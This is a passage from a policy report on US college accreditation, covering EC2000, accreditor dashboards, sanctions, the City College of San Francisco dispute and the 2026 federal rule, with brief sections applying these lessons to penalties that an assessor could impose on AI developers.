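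Volkwein and colleagues conclude that EC2000 drove the change even in programmes not yet reviewed, because every programme had known since 1996 that a review was coming. The dates fit this explanation, since the postponed reviews fell in 2004–2006 and many of these departments would have been preparing when the researchers surveyed their students. But the results would be the same if the criteria had no effect and something else had changed engineering education everywhere. Employers were demanding better teamwork, and the National Science Foundation was paying groups of engineering schools to try new teaching methods.

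The people involved also disagreed about the cause. Among programme chairs, 70 percent said ABET had a moderate or strong influence on changes to the curriculum, and 78 percent said industry did. Only 28 percent of faculty credited ABET with influencing their own courses, while 82 percent credited themselves. When the researchers separated these influences statistically, ABET's remained significant for every change faculty reported. Volkwein and colleagues accept that EC2000 was one of several causes, which is about as much as the evidence can support.

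### Dashboards at the seven large accreditors

The accreditors of whole colleges instead mostly left their standards on student achievement open-ended and adopted tools for examining data on it. *Understanding the Impact of Data-Driven Accreditor Practices on Student Outcomes* (Childress, Pisacreta and Ward, 2026) looked for four practices: public dashboards, public reports on student results, internal dashboards for staff and reviewers, and policies on peer benchmarking (comparing a college with similar ones).

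| Accreditor | First practice adopted | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Higher Learning Commission (HLC) | Internal dashboard | 2010 |
| Middle States Commission on Higher Education | Internal dashboard | 2018 |
| WSCUC | Peer benchmarking | 2020 |
| Northwest Commission on Colleges and Universities (NWCCU) | Peer benchmarking | 2020 |
| SACSCOC | Internal dashboard | 2021 |
| New England Commission of Higher Education (NECHE) | Internal dashboard | 2023 |
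| Accrediting Commission for Community and Junior Colleges | Internal dashboard | 2024 |

Childress and colleagues used difference-in-differences, as the Chilean study of degree programmes did, to compare colleges whose accreditors had adopted any of these practices with colleges whose accreditors had not yet done so. The data cover roughly 1,400 colleges over the ten academic years ending in 2022–23, excluding HLC's colleges because HLC had adopted its dashboard before the period began. The table gives the estimated effects, with standard errors in brackets.

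| Result | Four-year colleges | Two-year colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation rate (percentage points) | +0.28 (0.22) | +0.70 (0.37) |
| Full-time students returning for a second year (percentage points) | +0.54 (0.22) | +0.60 (0.42) |
| Borrowers defaulting within three years (percentage points) | −0.42 (0.08) | −0.03 (0.27) |
| Degrees and certificates per 100 students | +0.07 (0.19) | −3.15 (0.67) |

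Three of the eight estimates are significant at the 5 percent level. One shows a small improvement in the share of students returning, equivalent to about five more students coming back the next year at a four-year college with 1,000 new students. The other two are less credible. Two-year colleges awarded fewer degrees and certificates after adoption, but their figures had already been moving differently from the comparison group's, so the researchers treat this estimate as biased. Default rates at four-year colleges had also been moving differently before adoption. In addition, the federal government paused student loan payments in March 2020, which lowered default rates across the country, probably by different amounts at different colleges.

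The gains also faded. In a version of the model that let the effect change over time, the share of students returning at four-year colleges rose by 0.75 points when the accreditor adopted a dashboard and then fell by 0.22 points a year, so the gain would disappear in a little over three years. Graduation rates at two-year colleges rose by 1.65 points and then fell by 0.65 points a year. The sudden rise in graduation is odd, because most of the students counted in a given year's rate enrolled long before the dashboard was adopted. Colleges might have hurried a few nearly finished students through, as Chilean programmes may have done, or the rise might have nothing to do with dashboards.

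Childress and colleagues found no sign that accreditors that adopted several of the practices got better results than those that adopted only one, a difference one might expect if the practices worked. At four-year colleges, each extra practice was associated with a change of only 0.14 points in the graduation rate and 0.08 points in the share of students returning, and neither change was statistically significant.

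### Why 1,400 colleges are really six cases

The study calculates its margins of error as if each college were a separate piece of evidence. But accreditors made the decisions, and all the colleges under one accreditor switched in the same year. Counting more colleges under the same accreditor does not improve the test, because something else may have affected them all. With HLC excluded, the study has six accreditors, one of which adopted nothing until after the data ended.

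Anything else that affected one accreditor's colleges around the time its dashboard appeared would therefore look like an effect of the dashboard. WSCUC and NWCCU both adopted their first practice in 2020, when the pandemic closed campuses, for longer in some states than in others. The researchers adjusted for state unemployment but not for closures. Margins of error based on six accreditors would probably be much wider, and the gain in returning students might no longer be distinguishable from zero. With so few accreditors, the study could also have missed a useful effect.

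With so few accreditors, a single wrong date could also change the results. Childress and colleagues write that SACSCOC has used internal dashboards since 2018, but their table and model use 2021. Only WSCUC and NWCCU had a public dashboard before the data ended, so the study mainly tests the effect of giving figures to accreditors and their reviewers, and provides much less evidence about the effect of publishing them.

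### The 2008 law and the 2016 federal dashboards

Ithaka S+R's earlier study, *Overseeing the Overseers* (2022), was more hopeful about publicity. It examined two changes in federal oversight. One was the 2008 law that gave colleges more freedom to define success for their students and required accreditors to address issues such as credit transfer and fraud in distance education. SACSCOC's changes in response to the law took effect in 2012, and the researchers compared colleges that began their reviews after that date with those that began earlier.

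They found no significant effect on students' results. Colleges under the new rules awarded about one more bachelor's degree per 100 students, with a standard error just as large, and the difference in median student debt was only $47. A large effect would have been surprising, since the law relaxed the standards on achievement. The test was also weak, because the figures on results stopped in 2014 and the colleges reviewed under the new rules did not receive their decisions until 2015 or later. SACSCOC was about 3 percentage points more likely to deny reaffirmation to colleges reviewed under the new rules, a statistically significant difference, but it did not impose more sanctions overall.

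The other change came in 2016, after Corinthian's collapse. NACIQI, the federal advisory committee, began using dashboards that compared accreditors by their colleges' graduation rates, debt and loan defaults, and its members questioned accreditors about the figures in public. Afterwards, the yearly trend in graduation rates at four-year colleges improved by 0.7 percentage points. At shorter programmes, graduation rates jumped by 1.3 points and then also improved faster than before, and default rates fell by about half a point.

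These gains in graduation rates are larger than the 2026 study's main estimates, but every college eligible for federal aid had an accreditor that answered to NACIQI, so there was no comparison group. The government had also launched the College Scorecard, a public website with figures on each college, in 2015. When the researchers moved the assumed starting date back to 2015, they again found improvements. The method therefore could not show whether the gains came from NACIQI's dashboards, the Scorecard, or a general improvement in the mid-2010s. Ithaka S+R concluded in 2022 that publicity might be the quickest way to improve results. Its 2026 study, which had a comparison group, though a poor one, concluded that transparency alone does little.

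### Figures as a starting point for discussion

Accreditors' own descriptions suggest why the dashboards may have had so little effect. Stahl (2024), NWCCU's vice president for data, assured colleges in *Update on NWCCU's Data Dashboard and Decision Support System* that the accreditor does not use the dashboards to make "automated or solely" data-driven decisions on accreditation. In its guide, NECHE (2026) offers "discussion starters" and asks colleges which trends they need to explain or qualify with other data. Drawing on interviews with accreditors' presidents and former NACIQI members, Ithaka S+R's *Accreditation, Outcomes, and Accountability* similarly reports that data often served as context and seldom as the main reason for a decision.

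NACIQI was in much the same position, because federal recognition does not depend on how well an accreditor's colleges perform (Fried, *Beyond Standards*, 2024). In 2023, seven years after the dashboards appeared, a NACIQI subcommittee was still recommending that accreditors at least comment on them, according to ACTA's *Why Are So Many College Presidents Resigning?* (2023).

Some accreditors act on the figures. WSCUC's *Key Indicators Dashboard Updated with New IPEDS Data* states that its dashboard informs the commission's recommendations. Middle States follows up with colleges that fall below its key indicators, and in 2023 it requested 81 further reports about student achievement. But these steps are much milder than sanctions, and WSCUC's letters showed that its sanctions more often concerned money and management.

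Accreditors also have a good reason not to base decisions on the figures alone, since the federal graduation rate can leave out many students. Inside Higher Ed published the example of a large public university in WSCUC's region whose graduation rate was 30 percent by the federal measure and 61 percent by a measure that counted all students. A commission that acted only on the lower figure would have been unfair to the university.

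### Why engineering seems to have changed more

EC2000 gave departments something definite to do. A lecturer who learns that graduates must be able to work in teams can set a group project next term. A college president who sees a low graduation rate on a dashboard must first work out whether students are leaving because of teaching, money or family, some of which the college can't control. EC2000 was also part of a review that programmes had to pass, whereas colleges had no reason to fear a dashboard. The 48 programmes that postponed EC2000 evidently expected the new criteria to be hard to meet.

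Dealing with a single profession probably helped ABET. Seven in ten employers rated all 11 outcomes at least moderately important, while there is no similar agreement on what graduation rate is good for both a community college and a research university. But this can't be the whole explanation. Volkwein and colleagues point out that seven of the 11 outcomes appear on most lists of what any graduate should learn, so accreditors of whole colleges could have named some common outcomes too.

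Weaker measurement in the engineering study may explain much of the remaining difference. That study relied on people's own reports of whether they and their courses had improved, while the dashboard study counted students in federal records. If Childress and colleagues had surveyed college administrators, many might have said that dashboards made them pay more attention to results. Lattuca and colleagues might have found very little change if they had obtained the examination scores, because the scores would have covered mainly technical knowledge, and even the graduates reported almost no change there. The data that programmes collect for ABET would not resolve this, because they are generally too inaccurate and statistically weak to judge changes over several years, according to *Impact Evaluations of Engineering Programs Using ABET Student Outcomes*.

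EC2000 probably changed what engineering departments taught, since chairs and faculty both reported changes and employers noticed some improvement in the relevant skills. How much more students learned is unknown. The most plausible reason for the difference between the two attempts is that ABET combined named outcomes with a compulsory review, but two cases are too few to tell which mattered more.

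Publishing how often an AI model fails a safety test may inform customers and researchers, but these cases give little reason to expect lasting improvement if nobody has to act on the figure. An assessor should require a response to each serious failure, such as repairing the safeguard and passing a new test before release, and should name who decides whether the response is good enough. Outsiders should also run comparable tests before and after the repair, because a developer's own view that its safeguards have improved is no better evidence than the engineering graduates' ratings of themselves.

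## What sanctions do to colleges, and why the heaviest is rarely used

Colleges enrol fewer students after SACSCOC, the southern accreditor, sanctions them. Christopher Burnett, an education researcher, used 13 years of data on 847 SACSCOC colleges and followed enrolment for six years after each sanction. In a summary for The Conversation, Burnett reported that enrolment was 5 to 10 percent lower after a warning or probation, mostly in the second to fourth years.

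The effect on enrollment differed by type of college. At private nonprofit universities, enrollment was down about 7.7 percent two years after even a warning. Public colleges lost students only after probation. Four-year public universities were down about 5.5 percent after two years, or 1,100 students at a university of 20,000. Two-year public colleges lost about 9.4 percent, and the decline came sooner. *Accreditation sanctions and community college enrollment* (Burnett, 2021) also found a decline at community colleges in the year after a sanction.

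The main doubt about these figures is that the problems behind a sanction may themselves drive students away. Burnett checked that enrolment had not already been falling and allowed for other possible causes, such as graduation rates. A long decline is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a scandal could still have broken shortly before the accreditor acted. Financial trouble could also explain the figures. WSCUC's letters showed that sanctions often concern finance, and a college with a deficit may cut programmes even without a sanction.

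Burnett told Higher Ed Dive that colleges might also react to a sanction by closing programmes or raising their admission standards, which would reduce enrolment even if no applicant had heard of the sanction. Federal law requires a college on probation to notify current and prospective students within seven business days, but Burnett could not tell whether students received or understood the notice. The two-year delay arises because most students who have already started a degree stay, so total enrolment falls only as smaller classes replace larger ones. This happens faster at a two-year college.

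If the effect is real, warning a college about its budget can make the budget worse, because the college then loses 8 percent of its students. Historically Black colleges may bear more of this harm, since Burnett found in another study that they were more likely than other colleges to receive a SACSCOC sanction.

### The loan-default rule of the 1990s

A college on probation keeps its federal aid. The best evidence on what happens when a college loses it comes from a penalty that the federal government imposed without accreditors. Under rules enacted in 1989, the Education Department calculated the share of each college's former borrowers who defaulted within two years of starting to repay. A college lost access to federal loans if its rate was 25 percent or more for three years in a row, and it could lose all federal aid if its rate was above 40 percent in a single year. The limits were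 higher at first. The penalty lasted for at least the rest of the year in which it was imposed and the next two years.

Close to 3,000 for-profit colleges had taken part in federal aid before the rule. The department announced the first penalties in September 1991, and four years later it had imposed them on more than 1,200 for-profit colleges.

*Where Do Students Go When For-Profit Colleges Lose Federal Aid?* (Cellini, Darolia and Turner, 2020) estimated that a penalised for-profit college lost 68 percent of its annual enrolment, measured by the number of students with Pell Grants, which are federal grants for low-income undergraduates. Local community colleges gained 60 to 70 percent as many students as the penalised colleges lost, and total enrolment in the area fell by only 2 percent.

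Their earlier draft, Cellini, Darolia and Turner (2016), put the loss at 53 percent over five years and concluded that community colleges absorbed all of it. The two versions agree on the direction, but the percentages evidently depend a good deal on the method. Part of the fall came from closures. In the draft, a penalised for-profit college was over 40 percent more likely to close within five years. The researchers could not see which colleges had won an appeal before 1997, so their estimates include some that kept their aid. The effect of losing aid was probably larger than they estimated.

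Students who moved may have benefited. Darolia's *What Happens to Students When the Federal Government Sanctions Colleges?* reports suggestive evidence that borrowing and default both declined in the affected counties. But it finds no similar shift in enrolment when the government penalised public or nonprofit colleges, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if a large public college lost its aid. The result also depended on a nearby community college having room for more students.

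The rule was easy to use because it worked by formula, so no panel of a college's peers had to vote to punish it. A college could appeal, which usually took one or two years. It could keep its federal aid in the meantime, but had to repay the loans from that period if it lost.

The formula became less effective over time. Between 2003 and 2013, only 27 colleges received the penalty, and 23 of them appealed successfully. Cellini and colleagues suggest that colleges may have learned to manage their default figures. Congress later extended the measurement period from two years to three, partly because many borrowers were defaulting just after it ended.

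### How often probation ends in withdrawal

Accreditors remove colleges far less often than the government did in the early 1990s. Flores (2018), in *What Happens When Accreditors Sanction Colleges*, tracked serious sanctions from 2010 to 2015 for the Center for American Progress. Accreditors use the terms "probation" and "show cause" inconsistently, so Flores counted them together. The table covers colleges whose outcome was known.

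| Accreditor | Colleges on probation or show cause | Lost accreditation | Still on sanction after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **National accreditors** | **188** | **34 (18%)** | |
| ACICS | 72 | 4 (6%) | 6% |
| Council on Occupational Education | 55 | 15 (27%) | 16% |
| Accrediting Commission of Career Schools and Colleges | 31 | 4 (13%) | Not reported |
| Accrediting Council for Continuing Education & Training | 30 | 11 (37%) | 40% |
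| **Regional accreditors** | **99** | **7 (7%)** | |
| SACSCOC | 28 | 3 (11%) | 82% |
| Middle States | 27 | 1 (4%) | 85% |
| Accrediting Commission for Community and Junior Colleges (ACCJC) | 25 | 1 (4%) | 100% |
| HLC | 13 | 2 (15%) | 92% |
| WSCUC and the New England accreditor | 6 | 0 | 100% |

National accreditors as a group look more than twice as strict as regional ones largely because two of them account for 26 of the 34 withdrawals. The other two, ACICS and the career schools commission, withdrew accreditation from 8 of 103 colleges, or about 8 percent, which is close to the regional rate. Flores also notes that many colleges under national accreditors are small businesses that depend almost entirely on enrolment and student aid, so more of them are likely to fail whoever accredits them.

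Regional accreditors kept colleges on sanction much longer than ACICS, which ended nine in ten of its serious sanctions within six months, nearly always by clearing the college. To show how much depended on the accreditor, Flores (2016), in *Watching the Watchdogs*, compares two colleges that received serious sanctions from different accreditors in June 2011. Infotech Career College in California was cleared after three months, while Mountain State University in West Virginia lost its federal aid a year later and soon closed. Flores acknowledges that the colleges' problems may also have differed.

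A withdrawal rate of 7 percent is hard to interpret on its own. It could be low because probation frightens colleges into fixing their problems, or because accreditors dread withdrawing accreditation and find reasons to avoid it. In the case of City College of San Francisco, the accreditor did vote to withdraw accreditation.

### The vote against City College of San Francisco

City College is a public two-year college with about 50,000 students in 2013. Its accreditor, ACCJC, renewed its accreditation in 2006 but asked for reports on several concerns, and accepted the last report in 2010. In July 2012, after a peer team's visit, ACCJC skipped warning and probation and ordered the college to show cause why it should stay accredited. The California State Auditor's *California Community College Accreditation* (2014) describes what followed.

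In October 2012 the college hired a special trustee to monitor its operations. A second peer team visited in April 2013. The team was impressed by how the staff had responded and found that the college now met several standards it had previously failed, but that it had not dealt with eight problems its financial auditors had raised earlier. In June the commission voted to withdraw accreditation, effective 31 July 2014. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that the commission did so because the college had fully addressed only two of 14 recommendations, and that the main obstacles were a lack of financial accountability and deficiencies in leadership and governance.

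The threat reduced enrolment long before it could take effect. Enrolment fell by 21 percent between 2012–13 and 2013–14, though the college was fully accredited throughout, while enrolment at community colleges across the state rose by 1 percent. SFist (2017) put the loss over the whole dispute at roughly a third of full-time students. These losses are much larger than those Burnett found after probation, presumably because San Franciscans kept hearing that the college might close.

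The state transferred control of the college from its elected board to the special trustee. In August 2013 Dennis Herrera, the San Francisco City Attorney, sued ACCJC on behalf of the people of California. The college was not a party to the suit. That same month the federal Education Department criticised ACCJC for putting its president's spouse on the 2012 peer team, and for including only one faculty member on each of the 2012 and 2013 visiting teams. In January 2014 a state judge, Curtis Karnow, barred ACCJC from completing the withdrawal while the case went on.

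### One year for City College, up to five for others

The auditor's main complaint was that ACCJC treated colleges inconsistently. Between January 2009 and January 2014, ACCJC sanctioned 63 of California's 112 community colleges, and 49 of them resolved the sanction in that time. Fifteen took two years, and six took between two and five years. Like City College, Solano Community College and Cuesta College had reached show cause, but ACCJC moved them back to lighter sanctions and gave them more time. It had cited Solano's special trustee as good cause for an extension, though City College also had a special trustee.

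Sanctions made up 53 percent of ACCJC's decisions from 2009 to 2013, compared with 12 percent at the other six regional accreditors. Even so, 88 percent of the college executives who answered the auditor's survey said that ACCJC's recommendations were reasonable. The auditor offered participants confidentiality, and nearly 86 percent accepted it.

Federal pressure may help to explain why ACCJC treated City College so harshly. The Education Department had criticised ACCJC for failing to enforce the two-year limit on noncompliance. Three commissioners then argued in a newspaper that the law did not allow them to give City College more time. The auditor replied that the college had received only one year and that federal rules allowed extensions for good cause. The commissioners were wrong about the rule, but they had some reason to fear the department. An accreditor that has let several colleges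 exceed the limit may be tempted to treat the next one harshly to show that it is strict.

The auditor also noticed that colleges with an employee on the commission were sanctioned less often. ACCJC sanctioned two of 14 such colleges (14 percent) during their commissioner's tenure, compared with 56 percent of all the state's community colleges over five years. The gap probably exaggerates any favouritism, because the first figure covers only the years when each commissioner served. Colleges that take accreditation seriously may also be more likely to supply commissioners. However, the commission deliberated in private and, unlike Chile's, published no individual votes, so outsiders could not check for favouritism.

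### The ruling and the renewal

In January 2015, Judge Karnow issued a tentative decision that ACCJC had denied City College a fair hearing and so violated California's Unfair Competition Law, Courthouse News reported. The commission had relied on findings of deficiencies that the college had no chance to answer in writing. KQED quoted Karnow's decision: "We do not know if the Commissioners would have exercised their discretion differently."

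But the judge refused to overturn the withdrawal of accreditation, reasoning that doing so would undermine the federal accreditation process. The final injunction in February instead required ACCJC to state all its reasons in writing and let the college ask for reconsideration. SFBay's *CCSF braces for ultimate accreditation battle* reported that the college would do so. Both sides were pleased. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge says accrediting panel denied San Francisco college a fair review* (2015), Herrera called the tentative ruling a wake-up call to accreditors, while ACCJC stressed that the judge had largely discounted the claim that its president improperly influenced the vote. As in the first ACICS case, the court ruled on procedure and did not decide whether the accreditor's decision was right.

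ACCJC had already begun to look for an alternative to withdrawing City College's accreditation. In June 2014 its appeal panel told it to consider the progress the college had made since the vote. The commission also proposed a new "restoration status", which could give a college facing withdrawal two more years to comply. A college could use it only once in 20 years, and if it still failed to comply at the end, it would lose its accreditation immediately with no further appeal. In 2015 ACCJC gave City College two years, according to AACRAO's *City College of San Francisco, Which Fought Accreditor, Wins Back Full Recognition* (2017). ACCJC's *Notification of Action on an Institution* (2017) records that it reaffirmed the college's accreditation in January 2017 after a comprehensive evaluation. The renewal was for the full seven-year term.

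### Whether sanctioned colleges improve

There is very little evidence on whether sanctions make colleges better. The most encouraging evidence is that 49 Californian colleges resolved their sanctions, but ACCJC, the accreditor that imposed the sanctions, also decided when to lift them. Full accreditation from ACCJC also didn't mean that a college met every standard. In 27 of the 48 cases where ACCJC reaffirmed a college's accreditation after a comprehensive evaluation, it also told the college to correct deficiencies or lose that accreditation.

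The California State Auditor visited four colleges, three of which had been through show cause. Their leaders said accreditation helped them find weaknesses, but staff generally believed they would have had to make the changes anyway. The work took money and staff time. Solano paid its special trustee more than $400,000. The employee who handled accreditation at Cuesta spent 90 percent of the working week on it, compared with 25 to 30 percent at a college that had not been sanctioned. None of this shows whether students learned more or were more likely to graduate.

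City College's later history suggests that nearly losing accreditation did not fix its problems with money and governance, the main complaints in 2013. According to ACCJC's *City College of San Francisco Action Letters* (2025), the accreditor placed the college under closer financial monitoring in September 2020 and extended it for a third year in 2022. In January 2024 it issued a warning that required the governing board to consider the long-term cost of its financial decisions, follow its own bylaws and stop interfering with the chancellor.

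This time ACCJC gave the college up to three years to correct the faults, and restored its full standing in June 2025, after about 17 months. It is too early to know whether the improvement will last. But the college satisfied ACCJC under a warning, without the threat of closure that had preceded its large loss of students ten years earlier.

The loan-default rule offers somewhat better evidence that penalties can work. Default rates at for-profit colleges dropped steeply in the 1990s, when the government was imposing most of its penalties, while rates at public and nonprofit colleges stayed fairly constant. Some of the drop must have come from the worst colleges closing or leaving the loan programme, which is still a gain for students. But the drop is weak evidence about warnings and probation, because those don't affect a college's aid.

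### Why accreditors hesitate

Withdrawing accreditation hurts students as well as the people who ran the college badly. City College of San Francisco had paid out almost $154 million in Pell Grants over five years, and without accreditation it would have lost both those grants and its state funding. The auditor concluded that it would in effect have closed. In the 1990s most students at penalised for-profit colleges could move to a community college, but in San Francisco the community college itself was at risk of losing accreditation.

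A large public college also has political allies. The city attorney, a faculty union and several state legislators supported City College. ACCJC's own position was threatened when the auditor urged the state to remove the rule that made it the only accreditor for community colleges. An accreditor that expects this sort of fight will be more willing to expel a small career school than a college with 50,000 students, and the managers of large colleges can work that out. The Chilean commissioners' reluctance to refuse large universities fits this pattern.

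The usual answer is to impose a milder sanction earlier. The auditor argued that a sanction in 2006 would have made it clear to City College that it was failing standards, long before the 2012 review. Instead, ACCJC asked for reports, accepted them and then went straight to its most severe sanction, without using the milder ones available to it when they would have done the least harm.

### Penalties an AI assessor could use

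An assessor whose only serious penalty was to shut down an AI developer would have the same trouble as ACCJC, since the developer's customers would suffer and its political allies would object. It would need several penalties between a critical report and a shutdown, each aimed at the part of the company that had failed. The mildest would be a public warning that names the failed standard and sets a deadline. The next could be an outside monitor, paid for by the company, with access to staff and test results, much like City College's special trustee. If the fault remained, the assessor could impose fines that rise each week, block the release of the next model, or withdraw one dangerous capability from sale and leave the rest of the product available. Suspending a whole model, or the training of its successor, would come last.

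Some of these steps should follow automatically from a measured result, as the loan penalty did, so that they don't depend on anyone being willing to vote for them. The assessor would have to change the tests regularly to stop developers from manipulating the result. Developers should be able to answer every finding in writing before a penalty takes effect, unless the danger is immediate. A developer that appeals against a block on sales could keep selling during the appeal where that is safe, but it should have to give up the revenue from those sales if it loses.

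## The 2026 federal rule and control over accreditors

In October 2026 the Education Department finalised a rule that uses its power over accreditors' recognition to change what they ask of colleges. The rule also makes it easier to start an accreditor and for colleges to switch accreditors. CHEA (2026) called the rulemaking one of the most significant federal actions on accreditation in decades. The rule could give whichever administration is in office control over accreditors, which is a different danger from the one at ACICS, where colleges controlled their accreditor.

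### From the 2025 order to the final rule

In a 2023 campaign speech, recalled in NPR's *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges* (2026), Donald Trump pledged to reclaim universities from the "radical left". As president, he signed an executive order on accreditation on 23 April 2025. According to the August draft of the rule, the U.S. Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), the order directed the department to resume recognising new accreditors and to make accreditors require colleges to use data on each programme's results, without reference to race, ethnicity or sex. The order also aimed to use accreditation to make colleges prioritise "intellectual diversity among faculty".

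New accreditors previously had to operate for two years before the U.S. Department of Education could recognise them. A college that wanted to help a new accreditor gain this experience had to keep its old accreditor too in order to keep its federal aid, and the department noted that colleges were often unwilling or unable to keep both. In February 2026 the department clarified when the two years began. The final rule drops the requirement.

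The law required the department to negotiate the rule with affected groups, but the department chose the negotiators from those groups' nominees. It gave the seat for taxpayers and the public interest to the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. After nine days of meetings, the committee reached consensus on the whole text on 21 May 2026, which meant only that nobody voted against it. According to *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization (AIM) Negotiated Rulemaking Session Two Recap*, published by CECU, a trade association of career colleges, the negotiators for students and for veterans were the only two who did not vote in favour.

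Some may have voted yes to avoid a worse rule, since consensus bound the department to publish the agreed text. In *Significant Changes Would Reshape Accreditation*, NAICU, an association of private colleges, criticized parts of the package but considered it a substantial improvement on the department's first proposal.

The public then sent more than 7,000 comments. Blake's *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight* (2026) reported that the department answered them in just over a month. Spitalniak's *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* (2026) reported that the department made "no substantive changes" to the August draft. The rule takes effect on 1 July 2027, but accreditors can opt in from January, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Adds Reviews of Campus Academic Freedom and Intellectual Diversity Policies* (2026).

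### What accreditors must do

These are the main provisions, as worded in the August draft.

| Subject | What the text requires or allows |
|---|---|
| Student results | Accreditors assess completion, licensing exams, employment and earnings relative to cost, for programmes as well as whole colleges, and include "minimum expectations" |
| Academic freedom | Accreditors check that a college protects it consistently, whatever a teacher's viewpoint, race or type of appointment |
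| Intellectual diversity | Accreditors check that a college has a policy to promote and "appropriately prioritize" it, and measures how students and faculty perceive the range of viewpoints |
| Race | Accreditors may not have standards that encourage colleges to break the law, including through any racial preference |
| New accreditors | They can apply for recognition once they have standards, procedures and one applicant, and must accredit at least one college or programme before they receive it |
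| Changing accreditor | The department accepts a college's reason unless it finds that the college is trying to evade the law, avoid enforcement or otherwise undermine the aid programmes |

Colleges with a religious mission are exempt from the requirements on viewpoint and intellectual diversity.

The demands on student results are weaker than they look. An accreditor must have minimum expectations, but the text gives no figures, and the Higher Education Act still forbids the department to set any. The text would allow an accreditor to choose a minimum graduation rate of 15 percent. Looking at each programme is still an improvement, because a college's overall figures can hide a very weak programme.

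The draft is more specific about faculty viewpoints, even though the Act also bars the department from regulating the content of accreditors' standards on faculty. The department says it only sets the criteria for recognising accreditors and leaves the standards to them. That distinction is hard to maintain when the draft requires accreditors to look for a particular policy and lists what the policy must measure. A court may have to settle the matter. The Alliance for Higher Education's *Public Comment Regarding the Education Department's Proposed Rules for Accreditation* urged people to object to the draft and noted that their comments would lay the groundwork for legal action.

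Supporters also expect the rule to cut costs, but the department estimates that it will add about 8.6 million hours of paperwork, mostly related to transferring credits between colleges. The estimate appears to count 2.35 million of those hours twice.

### An accreditor founded by university systems

One likely beneficiary is the Commission for Public Higher Education, a new accreditor founded by public university systems in southern states and backed by Florida governor Ron DeSantis. *College Accreditation Rule Finalized* (Henderson, 2026) reports that public systems in Georgia, North Carolina, Texas and other states say they will switch to it. The commission was still unrecognised in spring 2026, but its representative, Mark Becker, held the negotiating committee's seat for new accreditors. Established accreditors also had seats.

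There are reasonable arguments for such a body. An accreditor that specialises in public universities could compare each one with similar institutions, which would answer a common objection to minimum graduation rates. State governments also resent private accreditors that intervene in how public universities are run, as SACSCOC did when it put the University of Virginia on warning.

However, North Carolina's public system includes Chapel Hill, which SACSCOC put on probation over its false classes. If a similar scandal happened after the switch, an accreditor created by university systems would have to investigate one of its founders' own campuses. This conflict of interest would resemble the one at ACICS, except that the founders are arms of state government, not companies. How serious it is will depend largely on who appoints the commissioners.

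### Letting colleges choose

The case for the rule rests largely on competition among accreditors. Under Secretary of Education Nicholas Kent said that accreditors had "effectively served as a cartel to protect their interests". *Department of Education Releases New Accreditation Regulations* (Beltramini, 2026), written for ACTA, a group that supports the reform, described accreditation as a "closed loop". The department expects competing accreditors to cost less, innovate more and replace today's pass-or-fail verdict with graded ratings.

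The U.S. Department of Education cites two economic papers to support the idea of graded ratings. In a theoretical paper by Alessandro Lizzeri, a monopoly certifier reveals little about quality and competing certifiers reveal more. Competition could have this effect among strong colleges, which might pay for an accreditor whose ratings set them apart, but weak colleges have the opposite interest. The other paper, by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, found that restaurants became cleaner when they displayed hygiene grades. This is good evidence for publishing detailed grades, but county inspectors awarded those grades and the restaurants could not choose their inspector, so the paper provides no evidence for letting colleges choose their accreditor.

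There is hardly any direct evidence on what happens when colleges change accreditor. The department concedes that too few have done so for a rigorous statistical analysis, and that those that switch may differ from those that stay. Many colleges left ACICS after 2016, but they did so to protect their federal aid, so their experience would be weak evidence about colleges that switch freely. In its 2019 estimates, the department allowed that colleges with weaker results "could find more lenient accrediting agencies". It now rejects the idea of a race to the bottom because every accreditor must still meet the federal criteria, but those criteria are a weak defence because they set no level of performance.

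Accreditors differ enough in strictness for a college's choice between them to matter. The withdrawal rates that Flores found would have given a college in trouble an obvious reason to prefer ACICS to a stricter national accreditor.

The draft rule lets the department block a college from switching accreditors to avoid enforcement, but the department would have to establish the college's motive, and a college can nearly always give another reason. The draft is even more permissive about holding two accreditations at once. The department may not treat a college's reason for wanting a second accreditor as unreasonable on the grounds that the first has put the college on probation. A college could therefore start looking for a more sympathetic accreditor as soon as it is penalized.

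Critics also object to the lower bar for new accreditors. An accreditor with one college has no record of refusing or penalising colleges, which is the evidence the department most needs. The old two-year requirement was not much protection either, since ACICS had been operating for more than a century when it permanently lost recognition. Oddly, the draft lets the department cap how many colleges an established accreditor may approve when it moves into an unfamiliar area, but the same section has no cap for a new accreditor.

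A better argument for competition is that it makes bad accreditors easier to remove. If a single accreditor covers a whole sector, ending its recognition puts every college in that sector at risk, so the government hesitates. ACCJC was in this position in California. Having several accreditors would solve that problem even if colleges had no say in which one reviewed them.

The rule's measures against insiders mainly target trade and professional associations. An accreditor may not share staff or a building with an association for the profession it covers, or ask that association for its views on standards. *New Rule Changes the Future of Programmatic Accreditation* (Blake, 2026) reported that policy experts largely agree that such groups have too much influence over some accreditors and make degrees longer and more expensive, but disagree about whether the rule will help.

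College employees can still hold most of the seats on a commission, because the minimum share of public members remains one-seventh. Another clause bars commissioners from voting on standards that affect their own employer. Read literally, it would keep most commissioners out of every vote on standards, since an accreditor's standards apply to all its colleges. That would answer Cooper's objection to ordinary recusal, but the clause is so awkwardly worded that accreditors will probably read it more narrowly.

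### Steering colleges through their accreditors

In its estimates, the department assumes there are about 50 accreditors and 5,000 colleges. An administration that wants to influence all those colleges therefore needs to pressure only the accreditors, which are private bodies that depend on its approval. The colleges then have to meet the accreditors' requirements to keep their federal aid.

The Alliance for Higher Education calls this the "weaponization of federal funds" and argues that the rule will take autonomy away from colleges and disregard their faculty's expertise. Some conservatives are also uneasy. In *Rewriting the Rules of Accreditation*, Negus (2026) accepts the legal reasoning behind the ban on racial preferences but warns that such reforms "risk setting dangerous precedents" if a later Democratic administration responds in kind.

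Supporters reply that accreditors were already steering colleges. The draft accuses some of them of forcing colleges to adopt "illegal and discriminatory ideology and practices". Representative Tim Walberg, who chairs the House education committee, said accreditors should care whether students graduate and find good jobs, and should not push ideological agendas. This argument has some force, because colleges could not refuse their accreditors' demands any more than they can refuse the government's. *The good, the bad, and the vague*, by the free-speech group FIRE, adds that accreditors have sometimes failed to enforce their own standards on free expression. FIRE thinks the rule strengthens speech protections in some places and "invites trouble in others".

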